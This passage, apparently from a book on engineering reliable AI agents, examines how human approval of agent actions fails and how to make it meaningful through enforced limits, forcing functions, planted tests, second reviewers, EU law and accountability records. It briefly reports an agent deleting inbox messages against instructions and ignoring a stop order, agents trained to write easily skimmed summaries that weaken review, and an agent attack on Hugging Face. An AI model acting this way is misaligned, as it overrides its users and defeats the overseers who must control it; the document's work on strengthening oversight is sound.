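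A plan therefore needs limits that software can enforce. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her real inbox, although she had told it to "confirm before acting", and continued when she told it to stop. The server engineer could approve a plan to delete at most 40 backups, all more than 30 days old and none from the archive server. Separate software would check every command against those limits. If the agent reversed the date filter, the software would block the first deletion.

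Writing such limits takes time. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce the total time people spent once setup time was included.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

People who see a recommendation first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

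The company can reduce anchoring by asking the engineer for her own judgement before it shows her the agent's. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think when they might otherwise take a shortcut. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One version required an answer before it revealed the AI's suggestion, and another made people wait for the suggestion. Overall, people relied less on wrong suggestions with the forcing functions than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

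Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concludes from this experiment that friction changes behaviour but makes a system harder to use and doesn't affect everyone equally.

If the engineer had to work out every deletion herself, she would be doing most of the agent's job. It is less work for her to state one expectation first, such as roughly how many files a clean-up should remove. If she says 40 and the screen then shows that the command would delete 900, she has a reason to look for the error. Mitchell and colleagues note that recording a reviewer's view first also leaves an audit trail.

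### Naming the evidence

A reviewer can cite useful evidence only if the screen shows it. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent fills the attachment with raw invoice rows. A conventional prompt doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The researchers' fullest display shows the user's restriction verbatim, the exact file and recipient, and how the agent made the file.

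That display more than halved unsafe approvals and raised the share of correct answers to questions about the requests from 57% to 82%. But the volunteers rated their workload at 43 out of 100 instead of 27, and they approved 86% of harmless requests, down from 92%. When a violation depended on several linked steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as with a plain log.

This experiment tested showing people the evidence, which is easier than getting them to name what they checked. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions such as what assumption an approval depends on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text. For example, a reviewer could enter "checked the files" for any deletion.

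The company could avoid this by asking a question that software can mark, such as which of four dates belongs to the newest file on the list. If the engineer always answers correctly when she has read the list and otherwise guesses, and x is the share of lists she reads, then:

share of correct answers = x + (1 − x)/4

If she gets 70% right, she reads about 60% of the lists. The company can therefore estimate her review rate from real requests, and the question adds perhaps ten seconds to each. The questions need to vary, or she will learn to look only for the date. A correct answer doesn't show that she would recognise a harmful deletion.

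### Using planted tests as practice

Planted tests can train an overseer as well as measure her catch rate. Airport systems tell screeners right after they answer that a threat image was artificial, which gives them feedback they almost never get from real bags. In laboratory searches for rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people find more targets when these became rare again. Rarity had mostly made people less willing to report targets, not worse at recognising them, so the practice may also increase false alarms.

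The engineer could start each shift with six practice requests, three of them harmful, and learn the answer after each one. At a minute each, they would take six of her 30 minutes, leaving time to review only eight of her ten real requests. If all ten are equally likely to be harmful, the practice is worthwhile when it raises her catch rate by more than a quarter, for example from 20% to above 25%.

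Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed test should trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Any of these is more useful to the engineer than a reprimand, which gives her a reason to refuse anything unusual.

### Shorter shifts and manual work

Besides limiting each person's requests, a company can rotate reviewers. Suppose engineers catch 17% of the harmful ones among their first 50 requests and 5% of those that come later, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If 200 requests include 2 harmful ones, an engineer who reviews them all catches 0.16 of the 2 on average. Two engineers who split the requests evenly catch 0.22 between them, and four catch 0.34 together. Even four engineers would therefore miss most of the harmful requests, and the company would have to pay all of them to stay awake.

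The calculation assumes that fatigue caused the decline, which Anthropic's study couldn't establish. A much larger trial found no benefit from a measure against fatigue. In England, two readers examine each screening mammogram. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader work through each batch in reverse order, so that the two would be most tired on different cases. Among about 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. The result shows that a company should test a rotation before relying on it, but not that an engineer can review 200 requests overnight without tiring, because the batches were short and the readers were specialists.

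Rotation can also preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The engineer might carry out the maintenance by hand one night a month, which would take a night of her time but remind her how the databases depend on one another.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two engineers review each request separately and either can refuse it. If each catches 13.6% of harmful requests, the rate in Anthropic's study, and their misses are independent, together they catch:

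1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 25%

The gain is smaller if they overlook the same things or rely on each other:

| How the two engineers review | Share caught together |
|---|---|
| Independently | 25% |
| They tend to miss the same requests (correlation 0.5) | 19% |
| Each catches half as many because the other is also reviewing | 13% |
| The second approves whatever the first approved | 13.6% |

In the third row, two people catch slightly less than one person working alone. In a 2018 experiment by Dietlind Cymek, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated process checked it less often, and pairs detected its failures no better than individuals did.

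Cymek and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2023, when 42 people inspected circuit boards for defects. Half believed a robot had already checked the boards. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. Participants who worked with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2. If each of the two engineers' catch rate fell by a similar proportion, together they would still catch about 20%.

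To limit how much the two engineers rely on each other, the company can hide each one's answer from the other until both have decided. It can also send only some requests to a second reviewer, without telling the first which ones. The two should use different evidence where possible. For example, one could read the command while the other looks at what it did on a copy of the server.

The second review is worth its cost only for serious actions. A backup deletion with a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss has an expected loss of $2,000, which the first engineer's review cuts to $1,728. An independent second review cuts it by another $235 and costs about $3 in time. Restarting a program has an expected loss of only 50 cents, so a second review would cost more than it could save. If each engineer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, adding the second also raises the number of wrongful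 refusals from 6 a night to about 12.

Adding people is a poor substitute for better review. Four engineers who each catch 13.6% would together catch 44%, which is less than one engineer who catches 50%.

### When reviewers avoid the extra work

Adding friction to sign-off can fail because users turn it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything.

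Some people object to having to supervise an agent. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Several others skipped the reasoning the agent displayed because reading it took too much time or attention.

Any comparison has to include these drawbacks. Suppose a new screen raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 30%, but some teams switch it off and then review nothing. If more than 55% of teams switch it off, the screen lowers the overall catch rate. A company can prevent engineers from switching off the screen, but they can still click through it. It is better to add friction to the ten requests that matter and remove it from the rest.

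### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures partly to counter the loss of skill they expect in overseers. There is little long-term evidence on people who oversee AI agents, but medicine offers a close parallel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in Poland before and after clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. It also didn't measure how well doctors checked the AI.

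Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection, one of several, that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which suggests some adaptation, but Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions went on.

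Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that explanations still depend on the reader's judgement and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives stronger evidence for better tools than this reply suggests, but its sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so it can't show what happens after a year.

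A third objection is that well-aligned systems won't need vigilant overseers. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems. They also describe a feedback loop in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired people. The agents then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. This loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it. The attack on Hugging Face by agents in July 2026 is a stronger reason to keep overseers for now.

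Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining many measures, but they don't test the combination. Since every measure takes some of the engineer's 30 minutes, a company should add them one at a time and keep those that raise her catch rate.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

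- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate, and an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still approve requests without reading them.

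Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The checks need to be separate because a second person who just confirms the first one's answer adds almost nothing.

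The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Many agents fall outside these duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but lists mainly transparency and cybersecurity rules for coding and DevOps agents. An agent that maintains an online shop's servers would probably not be high-risk, though one that controls critical infrastructure might be. The paper also reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft.

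Data-protection law already applies and addresses empty approvals more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the exceptions for contracts or explicit consent allow such a decision, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

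A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Guidance from European data-protection authorities requires the oversight to be meaningful rather than "a token gesture", and to be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

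Article 22 could apply if the server agent blocked a customer's account for suspected fraud, though it doesn't cover deleting log files. If it did apply, the company would need evidence that the engineer had considered the customer's case and could have decided otherwise.

### Who answers for an empty approval

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they assign people tasks that, according to the evidence, they can't perform reliably. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person in charge instead of showing that the system works. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the planned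 oversight works.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its owner while the operator is harmed.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US investigators found that her inattention was the immediate cause, but they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

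Critics also call such a person a *liability sponge*, because she absorbs legal responsibility that would otherwise fall on the organisation. This can weaken the incentive to make a system safer. Suppose a flaw in an agent causes an expected $10,000 of harm a year and would cost its developer $6,000 to fix. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it will fix the flaw. If its contract makes customers pay for half of the harm because their employees approved the actions, the developer saves only $5,000 by fixing the flaw and has a financial reason to leave it. A company can usually shift less of the liability to its own employees, because employers are often liable for mistakes their employees make at work.

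There is also a good case for having a named person sign. Without one, everyone involved can assume that somebody else checked. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A named person can also explain a decision to those it harmed, which is difficult when the approval came from "the operations team".

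Baum and colleagues separate this duty to explain from blame. They argue that the principal remains answerable for what an agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The same reasoning is an argument against placing all responsibility on the engineer, who may have had no such opportunity. If her manager set the number of requests, chose the screen and decided how to treat a lack of response, the manager had far more control over whether the reviews could work.

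The company should therefore hold two named people responsible. The engineer is responsible for examining each request with the time and evidence she has. A manager signs off on the review arrangement, including the workload, the default rules and the latest catch rate. If that rate is 13.6%, the manager can't later claim to have relied on the engineer to stop every harmful action.

Holding the engineer responsible is fair only if she can act on what she finds. Zhu and Cai list the powers she needs, including inspecting the evidence, changing or rejecting a plan, pausing the agent, revoking its credentials and restoring a safe state. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers shouldn't benefit from the approvals they give. An engineer whose bonus depends on how much maintenance the agent completes has a reason to approve its plans without reading them.

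### What the sign-off record should contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that an agent should resume a consequential action only after "an explicit, recorded decision". A name, a time and the word "approved" would meet that description but reveal very little about the review. For the request to delete the folder with the month's invoices in it, a more useful record might look like this:

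| Entry | Record for request 141 |
|---|---|
| Exact command and affected files | Delete one folder of 3,212 files, 214 of them invoices |
| Evidence on the screen, and what she opened | A one-line summary; she did not open the file list |
| Times of opening and answer | 02:14:06 and 02:14:08 |
| Earlier requests that night | 140, all approved |
| Answer to the checking question | Wrong |
| Result if she had not answered | Stop |
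| Person who signed for the action | The engineer |
| Person who signed for the arrangement | The head of operations |
| Later findings | No other copy of the invoices existed |

The two-second interval, the unopened list and the wrong answer show that she didn't review this request. The software should have rejected her approval and prompted her again. If she had kept the list open for three minutes and answered correctly, the record would show that she had probably read it, but it couldn't prove that she understood the danger.

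Separate software should write the record, and neither the agent nor the engineer should be able to change it. The record should include a digital fingerprint of the command and the files, so that any later change to them makes the approval invalid. If the software couldn't determine which files a command would affect, it should record that this information was missing. The company also needs to record refusals and unanswered requests in the same detail, because requests that the engineer refused without reading wouldn't appear in a log of approvals.

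The record must last long enough for the harm to become visible. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a company might not notice that invoices are missing until the annual audit. Since these records also track an employee's behaviour minute by minute, the company should limit who can read them and for what purpose.

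An investigator should look at the whole night before judging the engineer. If she received 200 requests and had 30 minutes to review them, she had nine seconds for each. Nobody could have reviewed them properly in that time, so the person who approved the arrangement has to explain why the company asked her to.
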